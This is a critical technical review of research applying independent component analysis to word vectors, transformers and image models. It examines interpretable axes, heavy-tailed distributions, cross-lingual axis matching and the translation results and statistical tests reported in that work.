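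The best examples come from vectors trained on 78 million tokens of fiction. One component is high for sounds, such as "rumble", "booming" and "roar", and another for animals, such as "cats", "predators" and "rats". Their product is highest for "growl", "barking", "purr", "growls" and "whine". Of the top 15 words for the product, only "howl" is also in the top 15 for either component alone. Multiplying the sound component by a church component gives "bells", "chanting" and "prayers", and multiplying it by a door component gives "click", "clang" and "creak".

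Musil and Mareček also combined nine countries with four sports in the news vectors. France times tennis gives the players Benneteau and Monfils, along with the first names of two others. But the search always returns words, even when no word has both features. For example, China times Formula 1 gives "melamine", the chemical in a Chinese milk scandal, and "Vettel", a German driver.

"Nakajima" is a top word when the Japan component is combined with football, Formula 1 or basketball. Musil and Mareček attribute this to three athletes of that name and take it as a sign that the features are truly independent. But the other top words for Japan and basketball are "Nikkei", "Yasukuni" and "Sumitomo", which are a stock index, a shrine and a company. A very high value for Japan could therefore be enough to put "Nakajima" on that list. The example shows that a static vector can combine several uses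 of a name, but it is weak evidence of statistical independence.

For Llama 3, Musil and Mareček replaced products with yes-or-no features. They scaled each word's list of component values to length one and counted a feature as present if the component's absolute value exceeded a threshold. They considered two components related if enough words had both features. The threshold excludes words like "melamine" if they are strong on only one component, but someone has to choose its value.

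### Axes that reflect the corpus

The next words in the David component are "Nalbandian", "Plouffe", "Letterman" and "Goliath". The first three are the surnames of a tennis player, a political strategist and a talk-show host named David, and Goliath is David's opponent in the Bible. All four words occur near "David" in the news. Word2vec learns from neighboring words, so their vectors share a feature that ICA turns into an axis. The component is coherent and easy to name, but most people wouldn't use it to describe the meaning of "Letterman".

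Other components are just as closely tied to the news. One contains abbreviations for members of the US Congress, such as "R-Mich" and "D-Calif", and another contains pop groups. Of the components with one meaningful end, 35 concern sports, 28 numbers, 26 countries and 13 individual US states. One component puzzled the annotator until a search of the training corpus showed that its words came from a single author's blog posts.

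Components can also reflect how the text was prepared. In the 2022 version, Musil and Mareček also tried BERT, an early transformer that splits rare words into pieces. They averaged its contextual vectors over all occurrences of each piece, then averaged the vectors of each word's pieces to get word vectors. Most of the resulting components grouped words that shared a piece, often a short one with no meaning of its own. In the Llama 3 study, more than 10 of 512 components grouped words by their first or last letters, and more than 40 related to computer code, which Musil and Mareček attribute to the training data. A readable component may therefore represent a concept, a newspaper convention or a spelling pattern, and the intruder test cannot distinguish between these because it measures only whether the top words visibly belong together.

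## Heavy-tailed axes in static word embeddings

Musil and Mareček studied word2vec components mainly by reading the words with the most extreme values on each one. Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured the shape of each component's distribution, which connects interpretable axes to the theory behind ICA. If word vectors are mixtures of sparse sources, their distribution should have long tails along the axes ICA finds, but not along most other axes. The English experiments fit this prediction, although high kurtosis is weaker evidence than the other results.

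### From text8 to 300 axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram word2vec embeddings on text8, a 17-million-word sample of English Wikipedia. They dropped words that occur fewer than ten times, leaving 47,134 words.

ICA gives every row of its data table equal weight, so if each word had one row, "the" would have no more influence than a surname that occurs ten times in the corpus. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 words at random, with replacement, in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. The draw produced 14,942 different words, and they added the 15,058 most frequent words it had missed, once each. The final table had 115,058 rows but only 30,000 distinct vectors. A word that makes up 1% of the corpus fills about 1,000 of these rows.

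They ran FastICA with the log-cosh function for up to 10,000 iterations and numbered the axes by skewness.

### The same cloud from two angles

The whitened PCA vectors and the ICA vectors form the same cloud, since one is a rotation of the other. Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted this cloud along several pairs of axes from each method. Along the ICA axes, most words lie near zero and a few extend far out on the positive side, forming spikes. Along most PCA axes, the cloud is fairly round.

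The exceptions are the first few PCA axes, which reflect word frequency. The ICA axes show no pronounced frequency effect. A rotation can't remove information, so the ICA vectors must still encode frequency, presumably spread thinly over many axes.

Vectors that look like a round blob can still have structure. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) discusses a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that applies to large sets of high-dimensional vectors with nearly the same length and nearly at right angles to each other. Most one-dimensional projections of such data look close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. Word vectors meet these conditions only roughly.

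Yamagiwa and colleagues quantified the difference with four measures, all of which are zero for a normal distribution:

- skewness;
- excess kurtosis;
- the squared log-cosh difference that FastICA maximizes;
- the same squared difference with −exp(−y²/2) in place of log cosh y. This function levels off quickly, so a word 30 standard deviations from the mean counts for hardly more than a word 3 away.

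In plots by Yamagiwa and colleagues, ICA axes are far less Gaussian than PCA axes on all four measures, with scales that extend to 8 for skewness and 200 for excess kurtosis. But the log-cosh result was almost guaranteed, because ICA chose its axes to maximize that measure. The plots also include the original coordinates and random Gaussian numbers as baselines, but neither involves a search for non-Gaussian axes. A fairer baseline would be the axes that ICA finds in structureless data of the same size.

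### Ferrari = [cars] + [italian]

To interpret the axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues scaled each word's vector to length one and named each axis, in brackets, after the word with the highest value on it. Axis 16, [dishes], has high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles". Axis 26, [cars], has high values for "cars", "car" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also has a high value on axis 34, [italian], so they write ferrari = [cars] + [italian]. Likewise, "sushi" is [japanese] + [dishes] and "fellini" is [italian] + [film].

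The vector for "ferrari" is a sum of 300 terms, one per axis, and the equation includes only two large ones.

Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the words in the chart that illustrates this pattern by a rule that favors it. For each pairing of a topic (dishes, cars or film) with a nationality (Italian or Japanese), they took the 20 words with the largest sum of the two values, then kept the five whose second-largest value was highest. Their scatterplots are more representative because they include every word. In these plots, some words have large values on two axes at once, but none has large values on both [dishes] and [cars].

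### An intruder score without a judge

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran a word intruder test, using distances between vectors instead of a human judge or a language model. For each axis, they took the top five words and a random intruder from the bottom half of that axis. The intruder also had to be in the top 10% on some other axis. The score for an axis is

(average distance from the top words to the intruder) / (average distance between the top words).

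A score of 1 means the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other. The overall score is the average over all 300 axes and ten choices of intruders.

| Axes | Score | Equivalent cosine between top words |
|---|---|---|
| ZCA whitening | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.59 |

The last column converts each score to a cosine c between the top words, using the formula score = 1/√(1 − c). This assumes that all vectors have the same length and that the intruder is at right angles to the top words. ZCA whitening changes the original vectors less than any other form of whitening, so its score shows that the original coordinates group words hardly better than chance.

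A weakness of the score is that it uses the same vectors that ICA rotated. Two words with large values on one axis are close together partly because of those values, so heavy tails automatically raise the score. The score shows that the top words form tight groups, but human judges like Musil and Mareček's are needed to test whether people can name those groups. A single extreme word, however, lowers the score, because it is about as far from the other four top words as from the intruder.

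The most informative comparison is with varimax, a rotation from factor analysis designed to give each word only a few large coordinates. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' formulation, it minimizes a sum of products of squared coordinates. With whitened data, a rotation changes neither the length of any word's vector nor the variance of any axis, so the criterion simplifies to a constant minus the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates. Minimizing it therefore maximizes average kurtosis, which makes varimax a form of ICA that uses kurtosis instead of log-cosh. This also explains why three related rotations (quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony) scored exactly the same, 1.26.

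If the varimax optimizer found the maximum, its axes have an average kurtosis at least as high as ICA's, but the top words on each axis are much less similar to one another than they are with ICA. Outliers are the likely reason, since maximizing kurtosis favors directions where one or two words have extreme values. How readable an axis is depends on the number of words in its tail as well as on how heavy the tail is.

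The ICA score rises somewhat with the number of iterations, from 1.42 after 100 to 1.47 after 200, 1.52 after 1,000 and 1.55 after 10,000. The total gain of 0.13 is as large as varimax's lead over PCA, though Yamagiwa and colleagues consider these differences very small. FastICA needs only a few iterations when the data follow the ICA model, so the slow convergence suggests that word vectors follow it only loosely.

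### Keeping the largest coordinates

To find out whether a few coordinates really are enough for a word like "ferrari", Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the k largest for each word, as Väyrynen, Honkela and Lindqvist had done with count-based vectors. They then ran two kinds of test:

- In 14 sets of analogies, such as Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, the vector for "France" minus "Paris" plus "Rome" should be near "Italy". An answer counts as correct if the right word is among the ten nearest.
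- In six sets of word pairs, the score is the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of each pair and people's similarity ratings.

| Test | k | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Analogies | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Analogies | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Analogies | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Similarity | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
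| Similarity | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Similarity | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

ICA embeddings keep about two thirds of their full analogy score and 80% of their similarity score with only ten of their 300 coordinates. This is good evidence that the tails matter for ordinary words. If only a handful of words had extreme values on each axis, the choice of axes would barely affect the thousands of other words.

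The scores behind these averages vary a lot by type of relation. For the capitals of well-known countries, ten ICA coordinates score 0.90, compared with 0.97 for all 300. For comparatives such as "bigger", ICA scores 0.33 and the full vectors 0.42, while no other method gets above 0.06 with ten coordinates. But ICA scores less than half as much as the full vectors on past tenses (0.17 compared with 0.40), and it does even worse relative to them on turning adjectives into adverbs (0.02 compared with 0.13). On a set of 3,500 verb pairs, ICA, PCA and varimax all score 0.04 with ten coordinates, while the full vectors score 0.15. For currencies, varimax scores slightly higher than ICA, and both score higher than the full vectors.

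When Yamagiwa and colleagues rotated the original vectors without whitening them, the scores with all coordinates rose to 0.62 for analogies and 0.48 for similarity. ICA's rotation still worked best with ten coordinates, but its lead over the best factor-analysis rotation was smaller, at 0.41 against 0.29 for analogies and 0.39 against 0.34 for similarity.

The comparison is also mildly biased in ICA's favor. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried several ways of weighting words by frequency and chose one based on ICA's scores on these same tests. Weights proportional to frequency, or to its 3/4 power, worked best. This choice alone seems unlikely to have doubled the analogy score at k = 10.

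### Could a search through noise produce these tails?

ICA searches many directions for the least Gaussian ones, so it might find heavy tails even in noise. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows when this can happen, using purely Gaussian data with n points in p dimensions as both numbers grow. If p grows much faster than n, the data approximate any given distribution along some direction. If n grows much faster than p, the data look Gaussian along every direction. If p/n approaches a positive constant, a search can find some non-Gaussian shapes but not others. ICA users had already encountered this problem in practice. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) warned that the method produces spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise.

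Yamagiwa and colleagues answer this objection for a second set of vectors, made with fastText, a successor to word2vec. They used 50,000 words per language, counting each word once, in 300 dimensions, so the ratio of dimensions to words (p/n) is only 0.006. They add that many of the same axes appear in embeddings trained separately for different languages, which noise would not produce.

The small ratio is reassuring but not conclusive. As Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023) explain in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, these theorems measure the distance between two distributions as the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. One extreme word among 50,000 changes that function by only 0.00002, yet it can dominate the kurtosis.

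A rough calculation shows how much kurtosis a search for heavy-tailed axes could create from noise. In 300-dimensional Gaussian noise, every point lies about √300 ≈ 17.3 from the center. An axis aimed directly at one point gives that point a value of 17.3 and leaves the other values close to normal. The fourth power of 17.3 is about 90,000, which adds 1.8 to the kurtosis when averaged over 50,000 points. Aiming at the most distant point might add a little over 3. Searching through noise therefore can't explain the typical axis in Yamagiwa and colleagues' results, where the median excess kurtosis is 30.1 for English fastText and 11.8 for Chinese, the lowest of their seven languages.

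A few unusual words could still produce high excess kurtosis, because some real word vectors may lie much farther out than Gaussian noise would. With 50,000 words, 150 words at a value of 10 produce an excess kurtosis of about 30, but so does one word at 35. Skewness can distinguish these cases, since it is about 3 in the first and 0.9 in the second. If m words share the value a and the rest contribute almost nothing, dividing the excess kurtosis by the skewness gives a, and either statistic then gives m. The English medians, 30.1 for excess kurtosis and 1.84 for skewness, correspond to about 20 words at a value of 16. The means, 129.6 and 3.25, correspond to only two or three words at a value of 40.

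This is crude, because real tails taper off and the two medians may come from different axes. Still, it suggests that a typical English axis has enough extreme words to form a category, while a minority of axes have enormous kurtosis because of a handful of words. Average kurtosis is therefore a poor measure of how much structure ICA has found.

Resampling complicates the text8 results because repeated rows can create heavy tails by themselves. Suppose every word had a random Gaussian vector and the rows were then repeated by frequency, as in the real experiment. A word that makes up 0.1% of the corpus would fill about 100 of the 115,058 rows, and an axis aimed at that word would have an excess kurtosis of about 48. English has dozens of words that common, so much of the kurtosis in the text8 plots could in principle come from repetition. The fastText vectors are cleaner evidence that heavy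 tails are real because they have one row per word. For text8, the intruder scores and the tests with few coordinates are more convincing than the kurtosis, since an axis built around one common word would get a poor intruder score and help little in the tests with few coordinates.

A direct check would be to find the axes using half of the words and measure their tails on the other half. A heavy tail caused by one word would vanish, while one caused by a topic like food should remain. Yamagiwa and colleagues report no such check. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a search for unusually low kurtosis, the opposite of a heavy tail, and found that splitting the sample this way exposes false directions but doesn't help the search find true ones.

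Limited data can also cause ICA to miss real axes. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved that in a simple artificial model, FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions. The best efficient methods need about d². In 300 dimensions, d⁴ is 8.1 billion, which is more words than any language has, and d² is 90,000. FastICA needs fewer samples when the data are strongly non-Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues found that it succeeded with about d² samples on small patches of photographs. The [cars] and [dishes] axes were probably among the easiest to find, and word vectors may contain weaker features that ICA can't recover from a vocabulary of this size.

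## Axes shared across languages, training methods and images

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, on the transformer BERT and on five image models, then looked for matching axes. If an axis like [cars] turns up in other languages and in differently trained models, it is less likely to depend on English, on one particular corpus, or on the random point from which FastICA started. They concluded that the axes are nearly universal across languages, algorithms and modalities (here, words and images). Many axes recur, but other researchers using a stricter test found far fewer shared axes than "nearly universal" suggests.

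### Seven languages, analyzed separately

The languages were English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The word vectors came from fastText, whose developers trained a separate set for each language on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, according to fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages*. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose 50,000 words per language, starting with those in a set of bilingual dictionaries and then adding the most frequent remaining words. They ran ICA separately on each language's 300-dimensional vectors. The axes had not yet been matched across languages, so the twelfth Spanish axis had no particular relation to the twelfth English one.

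The bilingual dictionaries then served to find out which axes correspond:

1. Collect the translation pairs whose words are in both vocabularies. For English and Spanish there were 11,965 pairs but only 4,991 different English words, since many words have several translations.
2. Correlate every English axis with every Spanish axis over these pairs, which gives 300 × 300 = 90,000 correlations. A high correlation means that words with large values on the English axis tend to have translations with large values on the Spanish one.
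3. Match the two axes with the highest correlation, set them aside, match the best remaining pair, and continue until every axis has a partner.
4. Do the same for the other five languages, then sort the English axes by their average correlation with their six partners.

This procedure can reorder the Spanish axes but can't rotate them. Earlier methods for linking two languages learn a map from one set of vectors to the other. Even the methods that need no dictionary use both sets from the start, so Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA unsupervised in a stronger sense.

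Among the 100 best-matched axes of English and Spanish, matched ICA axes have clearly positive correlations, while most unmatched pairs have correlations close to zero. Matched PCA axes have weaker correlations, and many unmatched pairs have correlations far from zero. These correlations were published as plots, without exact values. The five ICA axes that match best across all the languages concern first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

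A search through 90,000 correlations will find some fairly high ones by luck. If the whitened English and Spanish vectors formed exactly the same cloud, but ICA chose its axes at random, the correlation between an English axis and a Spanish one would typically be about 1/√300, or 0.06, positive or negative. The highest of an English axis's 300 correlations would be about 0.16, and the highest of all 90,000 about 0.25. Correlations have to be well above these levels to show that the languages share axes as well as the overall shape of the cloud. Yamagiwa and colleagues report no such random baseline, but their PCA results are a rough substitute.

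PCA probably does poorly because its axes depend on small differences in variance. If two English components have variances of 1.00 and 0.99, slightly different text can swap or blend them. ICA's axes are also unstable in directions that are nearly Gaussian, but they are much more stable in directions where the embeddings form a pronounced spike.

Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrated the match with a chart of the five strongest English words on each of the 100 best-matched axes, colored by the values of these words and their translations. The English part looks orderly partly because they chose the words for their high values. They didn't choose the translations that way, so selection can't explain why the translations also have high values on the matching axes. But the chart leaves out the 200 axes with the weakest matches, so it supports the claim of universality for at most a third of the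 axes.

Languages may share axes because their training texts cover similar subjects, not because of something universal about language. Wikipedia covers many of the same topics in every language, and people everywhere write web pages about food, travel and family. Vectors trained on English novels and Japanese legal texts might have fewer axes in common.

### From static vectors to transformers

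BERT gives a word a different vector each time it occurs. Yamagiwa and colleagues fed it sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark and collected 100,000 token vectors with 768 dimensions. They ran ICA on these and matched the resulting axes to those of the English fastText vectors. To compute the correlations, they paired each word's fastText vector with each of its BERT vectors. A word that occurred k times made k pairs, each with weight 1/k, so that frequent words like "the" didn't count more than rarer ones.

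The 300 fastText axes again matched much better with ICA than with PCA. The five best-matched axes were for first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. Words on the community axis, such as "people" and "those", have smaller values than the top words on other axes, perhaps because their meaning depends more on context.

In a random sample of three occurrences of "shore", two referred to the edge of the sea and had large values on BERT's sea axis. The third came from the phrase "shore up" and had a value near zero. At least in this example, the value depends on the word's meaning in its sentence, which is not possible with static embeddings because they give each word a single vector.

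Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) extended the comparison to more models in their follow-up, *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. They matched the axes of GloVe, another set of 300-dimensional static English vectors, to those of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, using 50,000 vectors from each transformer. More than 100 axes shared a meaning across all five models, while PCA showed no such axes.

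This result covers two training tasks. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, while GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next token from the preceding text only. The shared axes are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one training method. But only somewhat more than a third of the GloVe axes (over 100 of 300) are shared, and all of these models are small and were trained mostly on English.

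### Image models

The widest comparison used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as "king snake". Yamagiwa and colleagues ran 100 images from each class through five image models and took the vectors from the second-to-last layer. The models were ViT-Base, ResMLP-12, Swin-S, ResNet-18 and RegNetY-200MF, whose vectors have between 368 and 768 dimensions. Matching axes between image models needs no dictionary, because every model can process the same images.

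The plotted correlations between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12 show a very good match with ICA and a less clear one with PCA. The strength of the correlations matters much more than the number of matched axes, because the matching procedure pairs axes until one model runs out, however weak the correlations become. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the ViT-Base axes that had partners in all four other models, which left slightly more axes with PCA (292) than with ICA (276). Random pairing would leave about 123 of the 768 ViT-Base axes.

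To connect images with words, Yamagiwa and colleagues split the class names into single words and looked these up in English fastText. This links the 100 photographs in the class "king snake" to the vector for "king" as well as the one for "snake". Despite this noise, some image and word axes match in meaning. One ViT-Base axis has large values for pictures of bottles and beer, and the matching fastText axis has large values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

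ViT-Base is the image half of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, so its training aligned it with text. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that captions can't fully explain its axes, because those axes also match the axes of models such as ResMLP-12 and Swin-S. However, the usual versions of those models learned from ImageNet's class labels, which are words for categories, so human labels could have given all of these models similar axes. Models trained on images without captions or labels would better test whether pictures and text lead to the same axes independently.

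### Translating words with matched axes

If two languages share axes, a word and its translation should have similar values on all of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by using the axes to translate 1,500 English words into each of Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. They first matched the axes on a separate set of about 5,000 English words and their translations. For each test word, they picked the most similar of the 50,000 words in the other language and counted how often it was a correct translation.

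The similarity measure was CSLS, a version of cosine similarity that corrects for "hubs", words that are close to very many others. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) introduced both CSLS and the dictionaries.

For comparison, two supervised methods learned a map from English to the other language from the same training words:

- Least squares finds the matrix W that brings the English vectors XW as close as possible to the vectors Y of their translations, by minimizing ‖XW − Y‖².
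- Procrustes does the same but allows only rotations and reflections.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also repeated the test after distorting each language's vectors with a different random matrix, which rotates them and stretches them unevenly. They used the 157-language fastText vectors and MUSE, whose vectors are already aligned across languages. The table gives the percentage of correct translations, averaged over the five languages.

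| Method | 157-language | 157-language, distorted | MUSE | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Procrustes | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The ICA scores are strong evidence for shared axes. A random guess among 50,000 words would almost never be right, and PCA, with the same dictionary and matching procedure, is right less than 3% of the time. ICA also gives correct translations into Russian, though less often than into Spanish (11% compared with 27% on the 157-language vectors).

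Yamagiwa and colleagues describe ICA as performing comparably to the supervised methods, but Procrustes is right more than four times as often on the original 157-language vectors. ICA equals or beats Procrustes only after the vectors are distorted in a way that a rotation can't undo, and least squares beats ICA in every column of the results table. ICA also relies on supervision in this test, because matching the axes requires the same dictionary the supervised methods use.

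ICA withstands the distortion in the distorted columns because it whitens the vectors first. Whitening reduces any invertible linear distortion to a rotation, so Procrustes would withstand it too if it started from whitened vectors. On whitened vectors, ICA's translation map is also a rotation: it rotates the English vectors onto their ICA axes, reorders the axes, and rotates back from the Spanish ICA axes. Procrustes finds the best rotation for the training pairs, so it must fit those pairs at least as well as ICA does. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't include Procrustes on whitened vectors as a baseline.

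They also left out methods that learn a map without a dictionary. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* introduced a method that trains a map until a second network can't distinguish mapped vectors from real target-language vectors. It then builds its own small dictionary of frequent words and uses it to refine the map with Procrustes. The method assumes that the two languages' word vectors form clouds of approximately the same shape, as *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) points out.

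*Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) lists six scores for this method on fastText vectors from Wikipedia, ranging from 44.0% to 82.3%. Four are within about a percentage point of supervised Procrustes, and the other two are about 5 and 8 points lower. Word vectors in different languages evidently share enough structure to allow much better translation than ICA achieves. ICA probably does worse partly because its test uses all 300 axes, and those without a true counterpart in the other language add noise to every comparison.

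### Why ICA did better on the MUSE vectors

ICA translates more than twice as many words correctly with the MUSE vectors as with the 157-language ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues think this is probably because the MUSE vectors are already aligned across languages. This explanation doesn't work if the alignment is a linear map, as in the standard method, because after whitening such a map is only a rotation, which doesn't affect the axes that ICA finds.

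In one experiment, applying a different random distortion to each language's embeddings destroyed their alignment but hardly changed the ICA score (43.27% before and 43.31% after). This confirms that the score doesn't depend on the alignment. It also rules out the possibility that FastICA finds similar axes because it starts from similarly oriented clouds of embeddings.

The vectors are a more likely explanation. MUSE uses fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia alone, without Common Crawl. Wikipedia articles in different languages often cover the same subjects, which makes the text more comparable. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) criticized tests of dictionary-free translation for relying on such favorable conditions, and found that earlier methods often failed in more realistic ones.

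The training task also differed. fastText's *Wiki word vectors* used skip-gram, which predicts a word's neighbors from the word, while the 157-language vectors used CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbors. Either difference could make the spikes in the cloud more alike across languages. Both supervised methods score lower with the MUSE vectors, so those vectors aren't simply better for translation. Training skip-gram and CBOW vectors on the same text and running ICA on each could separate the two causes.

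### Which axes return when ICA runs again

It makes sense to check whether an axis reappears when ICA is rerun on the same vectors before looking for it in another language. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran this check for English, Japanese and Chinese in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They used the same 157-language fastText vectors as Yamagiwa and colleagues, with 50,000 words per language.

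Their tool was Icasso, a procedure from brain imaging, where researchers had the same problem. It works as follows:

1. Run ICA several times from different starting points. Ten runs with 300 components each gave 3,000 components per language.
2. Measure the similarity of every two components from different runs by the absolute value of their correlation, so that a flipped sign doesn't matter.
3. Repeatedly merge the most similar clusters of components until 300 clusters remain.
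4. Give each cluster a quality index, which is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its components and all others.

For example, if ten runs return nearly the same component, the similarity within the cluster might be 0.97 and the similarity to other components 0.02, which gives an index of 0.95. If the similarity within the cluster is only 0.5, the index falls below 0.5.

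Li and colleagues chose 0.8 as their cutoff because the index dropped clearly after reaching that value. Brain-imaging researchers had already used the same cutoff, as *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* mentions. Of the 300 clusters in each language, 118 passed in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, most axes from a single run of ICA on these vectors are unreliable.

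Some of the unstable axes are probably arbitrary directions in the nearly Gaussian part of the cloud. Others may reflect real structure that FastICA hadn't fully separated when it stopped, since it converges slowly on word vectors. Icasso can't distinguish between these cases. A high Icasso index shows that an axis doesn't depend on the starting point, but the axis could still result from an oddity of the corpus.

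Li and colleagues give two unconvincing explanations for why some languages have more stable axes than others. They expected English to have the most because it is the source language of the dictionaries, and they suggest that Chinese has more than Japanese because each Chinese word corresponds to more English words and so carries more meanings. But the dictionaries only helped to choose the vocabulary, and only 6,903 of the 50,000 words were common to all three languages. Heavy tails don't explain the order either, since Chinese has many more stable axes than Japanese despite having a lower median kurtosis.

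### A significance test for shared axes

To compare languages, Li and colleagues used a test from Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (2013). The test was designed to find which patterns of brain activity recur in different people, and Li and colleagues applied it with languages in place of people.

The test estimates how similar two components would be if ICA had failed. Its null hypothesis is that whitening worked but the next step returned a random rotation, and that the true components of different subjects resemble each other only by chance. Under this hypothesis, the squared similarities roughly follow a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for values between 0 and 1. A single unknown parameter sets the distribution's spread, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar estimate this parameter from the average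 squared similarity between all the components of different subjects. A rotation doesn't change this average, so they don't need to simulate random rotations.

Testing thousands of pairs will produce some false matches. To correct for this, the method uses a strict threshold for starting a new cluster and a looser one for adding a component to an existing cluster, because claiming a shared component that doesn't exist is the more serious error. Li and colleagues set both error rates at 1%.

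They found 47 clusters, each with one component from two or three of the languages. Of these, 26 cover all three languages, 7 only English and Japanese, 10 only Japanese and Chinese, and 4 only Chinese and English. The results for each language follow from these numbers:

| | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 0.8 in Icasso | 118 | 64 | 104 |
| Components entered in the comparison | 118 | 118 | 118 |
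| Components with a match in another language | 37 | 43 | 40 |

As the second row shows, Li and colleagues entered 118 components for every language, although fewer had passed the stability cutoff in Japanese and Chinese. This is a design flaw, because at least 54 of the Japanese components and 14 of the Chinese ones were unstable by their own standard. They don't report how many of these ended up in the 47 clusters, so 47 is not a count of axes that are both stable and shared. A significant match with another language is some evidence that an unstable component is real, but that component still failed the stability check.

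Many matches look reasonable. In one cluster, the top English words are "boat", "sail" and "buoy", the Japanese words mean "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling", and the Chinese words mean "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling". Other clusters concern religion, film, mathematics and war. The top words are rarely translations of one another, so the axes share a broad theme but may differ in emphasis. In the cluster about language, the English words are "verb", "noun" and "word", while the Japanese words mean "fluency", "pronunciation" and "dialect".

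Li and colleagues conclude that about 30% of the axes are similar across languages, but this is a share of the 118 English components they tested. Of all 300 English axes, 37 (12%) have a match in at least one of the two other languages and 26 (9%) have a match in both. These figures are minimums, because the other 182 English axes weren't tested, but they are far below what we would see if nearly all axes were shared.

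### How similar are the matched axes?

A significant match can still be weak. The smallest correlation that could start a cluster was 0.147, and a component could join one with a correlation of 0.111. Two axes with a correlation of 0.147 share only about 2% of their variance. Many of the matches may be much stronger, but the number of clusters doesn't measure their strength.

The low thresholds may have a technical cause. Li and colleagues describe the compared tables as containing all 50,000 words per language, but they had chosen only 6,903 of these as common to all three languages. If the correlations covered all the words, about six out of seven pairs would have consisted of unrelated words. Even an axis that matched perfectly on the translated words could then have a correlation of only about 0.14, assuming that its values vary as much among the translated words as among the rest, so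 the test could have missed many shared axes. If the correlations covered only the translated words, a value of 0.147 would indicate a very loose resemblance.

Li and colleagues asked five people who knew all three languages whether the top words in each cluster belonged to the same category. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and interpret this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment. But Fleiss' kappa measures how much the judges agree with one another, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It could be high even if all five judges rejected almost every cluster.

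The share of positive answers would be more informative, and the published figures narrow it to two values. Two judges gave the same answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% expected by chance. For yes-or-no questions, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "yes" answers. Solving for p gives 62% or 38%, so the judges could have accepted most of the matches or rejected most of them. Including some mismatched clusters would have shown how often the judges accept false matches.

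Li and colleagues also tried to repeat their study with BERT, using translated TED talks, but ICA did not converge. They attribute this mainly to the small amount of data.

### Shared shape and shared axes

Later work on language models supports part of the claim without using ICA. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared transformers each trained on separate text in a single language. A check found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora, so this English is unlikely to explain any similarity between the models.

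They fed translated sentences to the models and compared the resulting activations with a measure called CKA. CKA is high when sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and rotating either set of activations doesn't change it. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 on one set of sentences, but 0.17 when they paired the sentences at random. Related languages scored higher. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic, which are unrelated, scored 0.64.

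Zhou and colleagues then fitted a single rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. They gave the German model a sentence to complete with the name of a capital city and replaced its activation with the English model's rotated activation for a sentence about a different capital. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer, so the rotation carries over information that the German model can use.

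This is evidence for a shared shape, which is a different claim from shared axes, because a rotation can align two clouds without identifying any meaningful directions in them. But if two whitened clouds differ only by a rotation and have pronounced spikes, ICA should find the same axes in both. Matching axes are therefore partly a consequence of the similar shapes that translation researchers had already been relying on. ICA adds a way to find these axes using one language's embeddings alone.

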